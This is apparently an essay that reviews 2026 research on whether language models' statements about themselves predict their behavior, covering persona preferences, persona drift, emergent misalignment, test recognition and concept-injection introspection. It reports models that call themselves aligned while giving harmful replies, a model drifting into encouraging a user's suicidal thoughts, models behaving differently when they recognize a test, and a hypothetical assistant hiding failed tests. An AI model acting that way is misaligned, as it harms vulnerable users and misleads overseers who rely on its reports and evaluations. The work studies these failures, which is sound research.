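According to the post, there is no evidence for a single coherent entity inside the model, and it may be "masks all the way down". The online RLHF Book recounts the essayist Gwern's reply that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. He is right that something computes the characters, but it need not have preferences of its own. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask?* compares a system without its own preferences to an operating system, which runs programs with many different purposes.

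### One way of preferring, many preferences

If the characters share some machinery, it should be visible in the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included math problems, stories, coding and harmful requests. They then used the choices to score how strongly the model favored each task.

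They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the score from the network's activations as it finishes reading the task:

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights for them, and *b* is a constant. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated at .87 with the scores for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. The list *w* also defines a direction, so the researchers could shift the activations in that direction and see whether the choices changed.

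The researchers next gave Gemma, which had so far answered as its default assistant, six other characters to play, each described in a paragraph of instructions. The characters included a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a slacker who avoids effort, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and has "no redeeming qualities". Kross's preferences ran slightly opposite to the assistant's, with a correlation of −.15. But when the researchers applied the probe trained on the assistant to Gemma's activations under the Kross instructions, its predictions correlated .24 with Kross's preferences. A probe that only measured what the assistant likes could not have produced that positive correlation. In all 42 combinations of training a probe on one character and testing it on another, the probe did better than the similarity of the two characters' preferences would allow.

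Pushing had a much larger effect. When the researchers added the assistant's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other, the average chance that the six characters chose the first task went from about 5% at one extreme to about 95% at the other. The researchers could make Kross pick the benign task against his instructions, so the direction does more than strengthen obedience to the character description.

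Gemma's characters therefore seem to share part of a mechanism for preferring things while they differ in what they prefer. Someone who can read the activations can use one character's probe on another, though it works less well. But someone who has only the assistant's words learns only the assistant's preferences, and even a perfect account of its task preferences would correlate only −.15 to .45 with those of the six other characters.

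Those six are harder cases than most operators' instructions, because the researchers picked them to be unlike one another. When they told Gemma only "You are a helpful assistant", its preferences correlated at .975 with its preferences without any instructions.

The researchers measured choices, so none of these correlations involves a self-report. In a few examples without character instructions, the push that changes choices also moved Gemma's rating of its own willingness, from 0 at one extreme to 12 on a ten-point scale at the other. But with the strongest push, Gemma also refused work as beneath it, so the high rating described its behavior poorly.

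The evidence that characters share a representation of preferences is weaker outside Gemma. Pushing had no comparable effect on Qwen. When the researchers trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the assistant's probe correlated −.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated .05 with the assistant's preferences. But the probe did carry over to characters that another group had trained into a small Llama model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the representation as "largely shared across personas" in its abstract on the conference website. A later version of the paper claims only that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better.

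Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences underlying all the characters, as some versions of the shoggoth view would predict, and found none. When a probe mispredicted a new character's preferences, its errors leaned toward the preferences of the character it had been trained on, and not especially toward the assistant's. This is only weak evidence against a hidden agent, because the test compared the errors with the preferences of characters the researchers had measured. It would have missed an agent whose preferences resembled none of theirs.

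### When the character drifts

A model can drift from its default character without being told to play another one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and recorded the average activations for each. They used the difference between the models' default activations and the average of the roles to measure how Assistant-like a model is at any moment. They then had other models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

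How Assistant-like a reply was depended more on the user's latest message than on where the model had been before. The message's content accounted for 53–77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. A calm question about conduct is therefore likely to get the Assistant's answer, while a distressed user may see the behavior of a different character. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the Assistant and ended up encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

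Leaving the Assistant character does not always lead to harm. Lu and colleagues had models play a role and then asked them for something harmful. The role's distance from the Assistant correlated at .39 to .52 with how often the models complied. But models playing a demon complied more often than models playing an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant. Replies close to the Assistant very rarely led to harm. These were fairly small models with simulated users, and newer assistants may hold their character better.

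If the model's self-description drifts too, a forecaster could detect the change by asking again. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stable Personas* with seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1. They told the models to play people with strong, moderate or slight signs of ADHD, and had each one talk with a neutral listener for 18 turns. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a clinical questionnaire about itself, and three other models rated its side of the conversation on the matching observer form. Scores on both forms range from 0 to 36.

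Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of the characters with strong ADHD rose by 0.2 points, while the observers' ratings fell by 3.5. For moderate ADHD, the self-ratings did not change and the observers' ratings fell by 2.4. A model that still had its instructions in the text could answer the questionnaire by restating them, regardless of how the conversation had gone. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern in a teaching setting, but only in unscripted conversations.

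The fall is about a tenth of the scale, and the raters agreed less as the conversations got longer. Their judgments were close to those of five psychologists on 20 short texts, but nobody made that comparison for the long conversations. Still, the result shows why asking again may not help, since the repeated answer stayed steady while the behavior changed.

### When training changes the character

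Fine-tuning can change the character in every conversation at once. One example is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad conduct from narrow training to unrelated subjects. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative questions, and asked the models whether they were harmful or harmless. The reply scores and self-report scores both run from 0 to 1, and were near 0 before this training.

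| Latest training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | .71 | .62 |
| Correct trivia answers, afterward | .43 | .14 |
| Insecure code | .39 | .36 |
| Secure code, afterward | .24 | .23 |

Across 15 models, self-descriptions followed conduct fairly well, with a rank correlation of .79. No model had seen examples of its own bad replies before it answered. In the second row, after the corrective trivia training, the models' self-ratings had fallen most of the way back, but their replies were still more than half as harmful as at the worst point. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would therefore have stopped the repair too early. Most of the gap between self-ratings and conduct came from the two smaller models.

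In a later study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that the match between self-report and behavior depends on what the model learned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material and showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports said they resembled the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet the security and legal advice models gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts to 97% and 92% of questions, respectively, as often as the first group.

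The models in the second group also failed to identify harmful replies as ones they would write. The researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own replies beside an invented one and asked which it would be more likely to write. It picked its own reply 97% of the time when that reply was harmless, but 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time. When the researchers repeated the tests on Llama 3.1 70B, the two groups appeared again but were less distinct.

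Training on insecure code therefore produced accurate self-descriptions in GPT-4.1 and inaccurate ones in Qwen. Part of this conflict comes from the format of the question. The Qwen models that chose the aligned description still rated themselves .28 to .41 toward misaligned on graded scales, compared with .04 for the original model. The choice between two descriptions did not detect this shift.

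The persona selection model easily explains the first group. A malicious character will call itself malicious just as it gives malicious advice, without needing access to the network's internals. Such a report may not be grounded, but it is still a useful forecast. The second group is harder to explain, because training seems to have changed how the character acts without changing who it says it is. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the activations related to harmful conduct and to self-assessment lie in almost unrelated directions, so one could change without the other. But this was true of all six models, including those whose reports matched their behavior.

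Three of the six harmful models chose the aligned description. If every harmless model would also choose it, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, in favor of the model being harmless. That makes it about as informative as a person's stated intention. However, researchers corrupted these six models on purpose, so they aren't a representative sample of the models people use.

### Don't people change with the situation too?

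Psychologists have argued about a human version of this problem since Mischel's *Personality and Assessment*. The low correlations he reported between traits and conduct suggested to many readers that the situation matters more than the character. To measure how much one person varies, Fleeson and Gallagher later asked people repeatedly how they had behaved during the previous half hour, and compared the answers with their general descriptions of themselves. *How Stable, Really?* recounts that people varied more from moment to moment than they differed from one another. The typical person was sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, and regularly showed most levels in between.

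The share of all this variation that lies between people is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* gives values between .18 and .33 for the Big Five. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* gives a range of .31 to .55 for behavior, so older people may be somewhat steadier. These studies mostly use people's own accounts of what they had just done, which could make them look more or less variable than they are.

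Yet Fleeson and Gallagher also found that people's general self-descriptions predicted their average behavior. The two results are compatible because the effects of momentary circumstances cancel out in an average, as they do for traits and single acts. "I'm fairly outgoing" can therefore predict a person's behavior over a month well even if it predicts the next half hour badly.

Models look far more changeable than people on the same kind of measure. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' first experiment, which used single replies, the assigned character accounted for about 90% of the variation in observers' ratings, and the choice among seven models for 2.6%. But the researchers had told the models to play opposite characters, and a good actor given the same instructions might produce similar numbers. Fleeson's participants were not asked to play a role.

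The difference between people and models in how much their conduct varies is probably one of degree. An assistant that is a little more playful in a story than in a spreadsheet is doing what people do. The difference in what stays the same beneath a role seems more like one of kind. An actor who plays a murderer still has her own aims, which stop her from hurting anyone. If a model plays Damien Kross and can send email, a threat the character sends is a real email. Nobody has yet found preferences beneath the character that would reliably stop the model from sending it, although the Assistant's trained refusals may survive some instructions. Not every instruction changes how a model acts, however. In earlier experiments, character prompts often changed what models said without changing what they did.

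The average is also less informative for a model. A person's mix of situations changes slowly, because they will spend most of next month in the same job and home. A model's mix depends on its users and operators, and one company's new instructions can change it overnight for thousands of conversations.

### An illustration

Suppose that a company's assistant says it will tell customers when it cannot solve their problem. The numbers here are invented. When the default persona acts, the forecast is right 95% of the time. In 10% of conversations another persona acts, and the forecast is right for that persona in a share *s* of cases. The overall accuracy is

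$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times s$$

| Accuracy for the other persona (*s*) | Overall accuracy | Errors per 100 conversations | Share of errors from the other persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5 | 10% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 9.5 | 53% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 12.5 | 64% |
| 5% | 86% | 14 | 68% |

In the last row, the persona nearly always does the opposite of what the assistant said. Overall accuracy is still 86%, but about two thirds of the errors fall in the tenth of conversations where the persona has changed. In those conversations, a customer would do better to expect the opposite of the forecast. If the company tests its assistant only on routine requests, it will measure 95% accuracy and miss the problem. If the other persona's share of conversations then rises from 10% to 40%, overall accuracy falls to 59%, even though both personas behave as before.

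If real assistants behave like Lu's models, the persona will change mostly with users who are upset, so the forecast errors may also be concentrated among the people they can harm most.

Human base rates already reflect how much people ordinarily vary across situations, so they need little adjustment for an assistant doing routine work under its usual instructions. When new instructions, an emotional conversation or fine-tuning may have changed the character, these rates probably understate how unreliable the old report is. Asking again under the new conditions is better than reusing the old answer, but the Qwen models that chose the aligned description would also have passed that check.

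## What can be checked in a model that cannot be checked in a person?

Weckauff and colleagues used the Qwen models' behavior to show that the models were wrong to call themselves aligned. Researchers can check a model's answer about itself in two ways that they cannot check a person's. They can put identical copies of the model in the situation the question described, as often as they like, and they can compare the answer with the numbers inside the network.

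### Asking one copy and testing another

A psychologist can usually test a person's forecast well only once. A man who says he would return a lost wallet, and then finds one, will remember both events, and if he finds another the following week, he may suspect that someone is watching. Psychologists therefore test many people once or a few times each, so a figure such as .47 describes the group, not the accuracy of any one member.

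An engineer can ask a model what it would do in a situation, then put it in that situation in a thousand other conversations. These all start from the same weights and none contains the question, so asking it cannot change how the model behaves in them. Binder and colleagues relied on this in their tests of self-prediction.

The engineer can use the comparison to correct the model's other forecasts. Suppose her coding assistant forecasts that it would hide a failed test in 5 out of 100 jobs, but it hides one in 30 out of 100 trial jobs. Its forecast was 25 percentage points too low. For that kind of job, she can use the measured 30% instead of the forecast. If its forecasts for several similar kinds of job are also about 25 points too low, she can reasonably add 25 points to its forecast for a similar kind she has not tested.

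Self-forecasts need a separate correction for each model and topic. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models greatly underestimated their own misuse of tools but hardly underestimated how often they would choose wrong answers to earn points. Naphade and colleagues also conclude that success at self-prediction does not carry over easily from one model or task to another. Even a correction that removes bias does not help forecasts distinguish cases where a behavior is more likely from those where it is less likely. For example, a correction would have made Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts of zero sycophancy right on average but left them identical for every subject.

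Copies are cheap, but running them again in the same scenario soon stops helping. If the engineer writes *m* scenarios and runs each one *k* times, the standard error of her estimated rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mk}}$$

where σ<sub>s</sub> is how much the true rate varies between scenarios and σ<sub>r</sub> is how much results vary between runs of one scenario. Suppose the average rate is 30% and the scenarios' rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. A thousand runs divided among five scenarios give a standard error of 9 points, while a thousand scenarios run once each give 1.4 points. Someone still has to think of the scenarios, which is slower than running them.

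### Rare situations, new versions and recognized tests

Some behavior is too rare to measure by running a model repeatedly. If a model never does something in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without the behavior are therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. An engineer would need about three million such trials to show that the rate is below one in a million.

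Testers can't responsibly test dangerous behavior in real use. For example, nobody should give a model real secrets and a real opportunity to leak them. Testers use simulations instead, and the results apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both.

Measured corrections also go out of date. When the developer releases a new version, the engineer has to repeat her tests, although she can automate much of that work. Psychologists have a milder form of this problem, since people change too, but not as abruptly as a model that is replaced under the same name.

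The most serious difficulty is that a model may recognize a test. Testers have found statements in models' written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chaudhary and others, which found that awareness of being evaluated grows predictably with scale in open models. The better models that developers most need to test may therefore be the hardest to test realistically. Recognizing a test can change a model's behavior, though it does not always do so.

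Let *q* be the share of tests that a model recognizes, *t* its rate of misconduct in those tests, and *u* its rate when it does not recognize a test. The tester measures

$$m = q\,t+(1-q)\,u$$

If a model hides failures in 2% of test jobs, but recognizes 80% of the jobs as tests and never hides a failure in those, it hides failures in 10% of the others. A tester who doesn't know this might take 2% as the true rate, and running more copies would only measure that 2% more precisely. The tester needs either an independent estimate of the share of tests the model recognizes or tests that look like ordinary work. Prompts from real conversations, which Karvonen and colleagues used, should help with common situations, but testers have few real examples of rare ones.

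People also recognize tests, and the human base rates include some of that effect. The Cornell students probably did not think the daffodil sale was measuring their honesty, while students filling in a laboratory questionnaire know that someone is studying them.

### Concept injection

Repetition shows whether a report matches conduct, but not whether the report depends on whatever causes the conduct. To test that dependence, a researcher can change something inside the network and see whether the report changes with it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, with a method he calls concept injection. It works as follows:

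1. The researcher asks a model to "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that it is possible to inject "thoughts" into the network, and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers it, software adds the vector to the activations at one layer. The text itself never mentions bread.
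4. Another model judges the answer. It counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the concept, and reports the thought *before* using the word.

The third step changes the original activations *h* into

$$h' = h+\alpha\,(a_{\text{bread}}-\bar{a})$$

where *a*<sub>bread</sub> is the recording for bread, *ā* is the average for other words, and α is the strength of the injection. The last requirement in the fourth step matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

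Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, so a report of an injected thought is at least about 7 times as likely when there was one as when there wasn't. An answer that reports nothing is about 0.8 times as likely with an injection as without, so it is almost no evidence that nothing was injected.

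Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often, so the injections had not simply made it agreeable. But the model often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones dominated its replies. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

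In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's earlier reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally answered no. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, it tended to answer yes. The result resembles choice blindness, but here the experimenter can trace the false claim to a particular change in the model's activations.

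These experiments provide evidence that some reports depend on the states they describe, but they don't test forecasts. Lindsey also warns that the rest of a successful answer may be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 described an injected thought as "overly intense", but the experiment didn't verify that description.

### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, that a model's report that something has happened is more reliable than its account of what happened. They repeated the earlier experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models detected many more injections than they could name. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

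Qwen's wrong guesses also came early, about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected nearly as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects an anomaly without information about its content. The ongoing injection then sometimes causes the model to produce the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people invent reasons.

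Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. When researchers injected a thought into Qwen, it often also said yes when asked whether another model had received one. They therefore focused on settings where this happened less, but in one of these Qwen still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it said yes when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often when asked whether it had received an injected thought itself, so these errors don't account for the whole effect. A control without any injection would have missed them.

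Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the network involved in detecting an injected concept. In Gemma-3-27B, they found features in later layers that favor the answer "no", and features in earlier layers that suppress them when an injection disturbs the activations. Naming the concept depended mostly on different parts of the network, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation between detecting an injection and naming the concept.

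They also found that the ability comes from post-training. The version of Gemma without post-training reported injections in about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1, false alarms fell to nearly zero only after preference optimization, which also made the older OLMo 2 deny having feelings more often. Preference optimization therefore taught the model to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. But some of what models learn in post-training also hides this ability. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, the model detected far more injections.

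| Model | Detected the injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | — | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma-3-27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

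The figures for Qwen and Llama come from each model's best layer for that measure and exclude incoherent replies. The studies also used different injection strengths and graders, so readers cannot use the table to rank the models, although the two Gemma rows are comparable. Removing the refusal direction lowered the likelihood ratio of a denial from about 0.89 to 0.39, so a denial became much better evidence that there was no injection.

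Telling a model that introspection is possible can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally denied injections, even though its middle layers contained a clear signal of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. In such cases, a researcher who reads the activations can find information that the model's answer leaves out.

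### What sets off the alarm?

Singh and colleagues argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test just by detecting that something is unusual. Every unusual trial in his design was an injection, so a correct answer could not show whether the model had detected the injection itself or only that something was unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt with an instruction, such as to be obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers offered a separate answer for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

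Macar and colleagues' results do not settle this objection. They show that detection involves more than a general tendency to say yes, but a more complicated mechanism can still respond to any kind of oddness. Singh and colleagues tested open models because outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used. The Claude models may be better at making the distinction.

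Whether the mechanism counts as introspection matters little for forecasting. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't understand fire and steam sometimes sets it off. The bigger problem is that a mechanism that detects unusual states may miss usual ones. If a model regularly hides failed tests, hiding another is not unusual relative to the network's baseline. People want forecasts of ordinary tendencies like this, and success at detecting injections gives little reason to expect accurate reports of them.

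*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these tests may be easy. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which one. At the most favorable setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time, where guessing would give 11.1%. But a simple linear probe that read its activations was right 99.1% of the time. When the researchers made the change a few layers later, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%. The probe also found the altered sentence in 37.2% of trials in an untrained network with random weights, so part of the signal comes from how such networks pass information along.

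The probe needs 288 labeled examples, while the model answers without any. But a company that runs such tests can produce those examples automatically, and then it has little reason to prefer the model's own answer. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's success does not show that the model uses the same signal when it answers.

### Making reports depend on their subject

If reports do not naturally depend on the state they describe, training might make them do so. Tang, Kim and colleagues tested this with states they could measure exactly, such as the activation of a single neuron (one unit of the network) while a model processes a particular word. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to report the activation's value.

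With ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. If the reports came from the neuron, they should have matched the new value. For neurons in later layers, and for words well before the question, they matched it no better than chance. The model had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from other traces of the same text. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. The resulting report is accurate but not grounded in the neuron's value, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

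They then included replaced values in the training. The quantity that training reduces was roughly

$$L = w\,L_{\text{natural}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{replaced}}$$

where the two terms are the errors in reporting natural and replaced values, and *w* sets their relative importance. (A further term kept the model's ordinary output from changing much.) The reports now followed most replacements. They also became more accurate for *natural* values in unfamiliar text, such as Bengali, where the older shortcuts worked less well. This is direct support for the idea that a grounded report is likelier to stay accurate when conditions change.

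However, the ability did not extend to neurons or layers that the researchers had left out of training. A developer could ask such a model about the signals it was trained to report, but could not use its answers to discover a tendency nobody had thought to look for. Tang and colleagues also say that reports about single neurons are not yet useful for monitoring a model. Atkinson and colleagues' attribution measure tests for the same kind of dependence in states closer to ordinary behavior, though not yet in single models.

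Examples in the prompt can also weaken a report's dependence on the model's internal state. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked them to report on states resembling emotions. When the prompt contained example answers that belonged to a different alteration, the reports moved toward those examples. The effect was smaller when the prompt stated which alteration the question was about. Konrad recommends keeping the internal change fixed while varying the examples, because a report that depends on the change should stay the same. The same precaution would be sensible for forecasts of behavior, since sample answers could lead a model to describe someone else's behavior instead of its own.

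### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also have a second model describe the first model's activations, instead of relying on the first model's own answer. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call the second model a verbalizer, and tested two such methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). Patchscopes copies the activations for a single word into the verbalizer as it completes a sentence such as "The name of the city is". Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for a whole passage and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

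These methods could help testers check self-reports. If a model reports that it is trying to help and a verbalizer describes its activations as a plan to deceive, a tester would want to investigate. But the verbalizer's description is also a model's output, so testers would need to check it too.

Li and colleagues found that some standard tests cannot do this. The tests asked for facts related to the input, such as the currency of a country it mentioned. The researchers compared each verbalizer with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the input text and the question but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only model both averaged .64 across six kinds of facts, and Patchscopes averaged .38. For Ministral 8B, LIT averaged .61 and the text-only model .68. A verbalizer could therefore pass these tests without revealing anything about the first model beyond the text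 that model had read.

They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answering from the reconstruction worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks, so the verbalizers might be doing something similar. When a verbalizer knew something that the model it was describing did not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge. What sounds like a hidden belief of the model may therefore be a belief of the verbalizer.

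The tests could not show whether verbalizers ever read anything useful. Newer methods, such as the natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, might do better on a harder test. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes that introspection must give more reliable information than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. That standard would also suit verbalizers. A verbalizer used to forecast behavior should at least predict it better than a model that has only read the conversation.

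### Checkable and accurate

Being able to check a model's self-report does not make the report more accurate. A shopkeeper who knows an audit is possible might keep more careful accounts, but a model's weights change only if developers run the checks and use the results in training. Until they do, an assistant's statement that it would report a failed test is no more reliable than it would be if nobody could inspect the model's internals.

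Checking measures the error in a model's statement about itself. Repeated trials allow a fairly direct measurement, because the tester compares the statement with the model's behavior. If the tester instead compares the statement with a probe, a verbalizer or some other internal measure, they also have to assume that this measure is related to behavior.

The assumption carries a lot of weight. Let *r*<sub>SI</sub> be the correlation between statements and the internal measure, and *r*<sub>IC</sub> the correlation between the internal measure and conduct. The correlation between statements and conduct must then lie in the range

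$$r_{SI}\,r_{IC}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{SI}^2)(1-r_{IC}^2)}$$

If a model's statements correlate with an internal measure at .90, and the measure correlates with conduct at .90, the statements must correlate with conduct at between .62 and 1. If the measure correlates with conduct at only .30, the range is −.15 to .69, so even a model that describes its own activations almost perfectly might be useless for forecasting its conduct.

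Gilg and colleagues' preference probe predicted Gemma's choices, and steering the model along the probe's direction changed those choices. A researcher could therefore reasonably use the probe to check Gemma's statements about which tasks it prefers. The check would be less convincing in Qwen, where the probe only predicted choices. A measure can predict choices under familiar conditions without capturing what causes them, and then fail when conditions change.

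Internal measures would be most valuable where repeated testing fails, in rare and dangerous situations or in tests that a model recognizes. But those are also the situations where researchers have the least behavior to validate the measures against. They can validate a measure on safe, common behavior, but applying it to other situations is an extrapolation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on a model's internals for safety.

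Psychologists face the same problem with worse instruments. A polygraph, or lie detector, records breathing, pulse and sweating, which change when people are frightened as well as when they lie. How much a polygraph can confirm a confession therefore depends on how closely those signals track lying. Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain of an awake patient and ask what the patient notices, which is the closest human procedure to concept injection. But they do it for medical reasons, at a few places in the brain, and cannot return the patient to exactly the same state to repeat the test.

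Singh and colleagues point out that every computation in a language model can be observed, while researchers who study people's knowledge of their own minds mostly have to infer the mechanism from behavioral experiments. Researchers can observe every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean. But they can also repeat, alter and undo a model's computation in ways that no study of people allows, so they should eventually be able to measure a model's errors about itself much better than a person's.

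Someone who has only the model's statement has no reason to adjust the human base rate up or down just because models can be checked in ways people cannot. If tests resembling the intended use have measured the same model's error rate on the same topic, they should use that rate instead.
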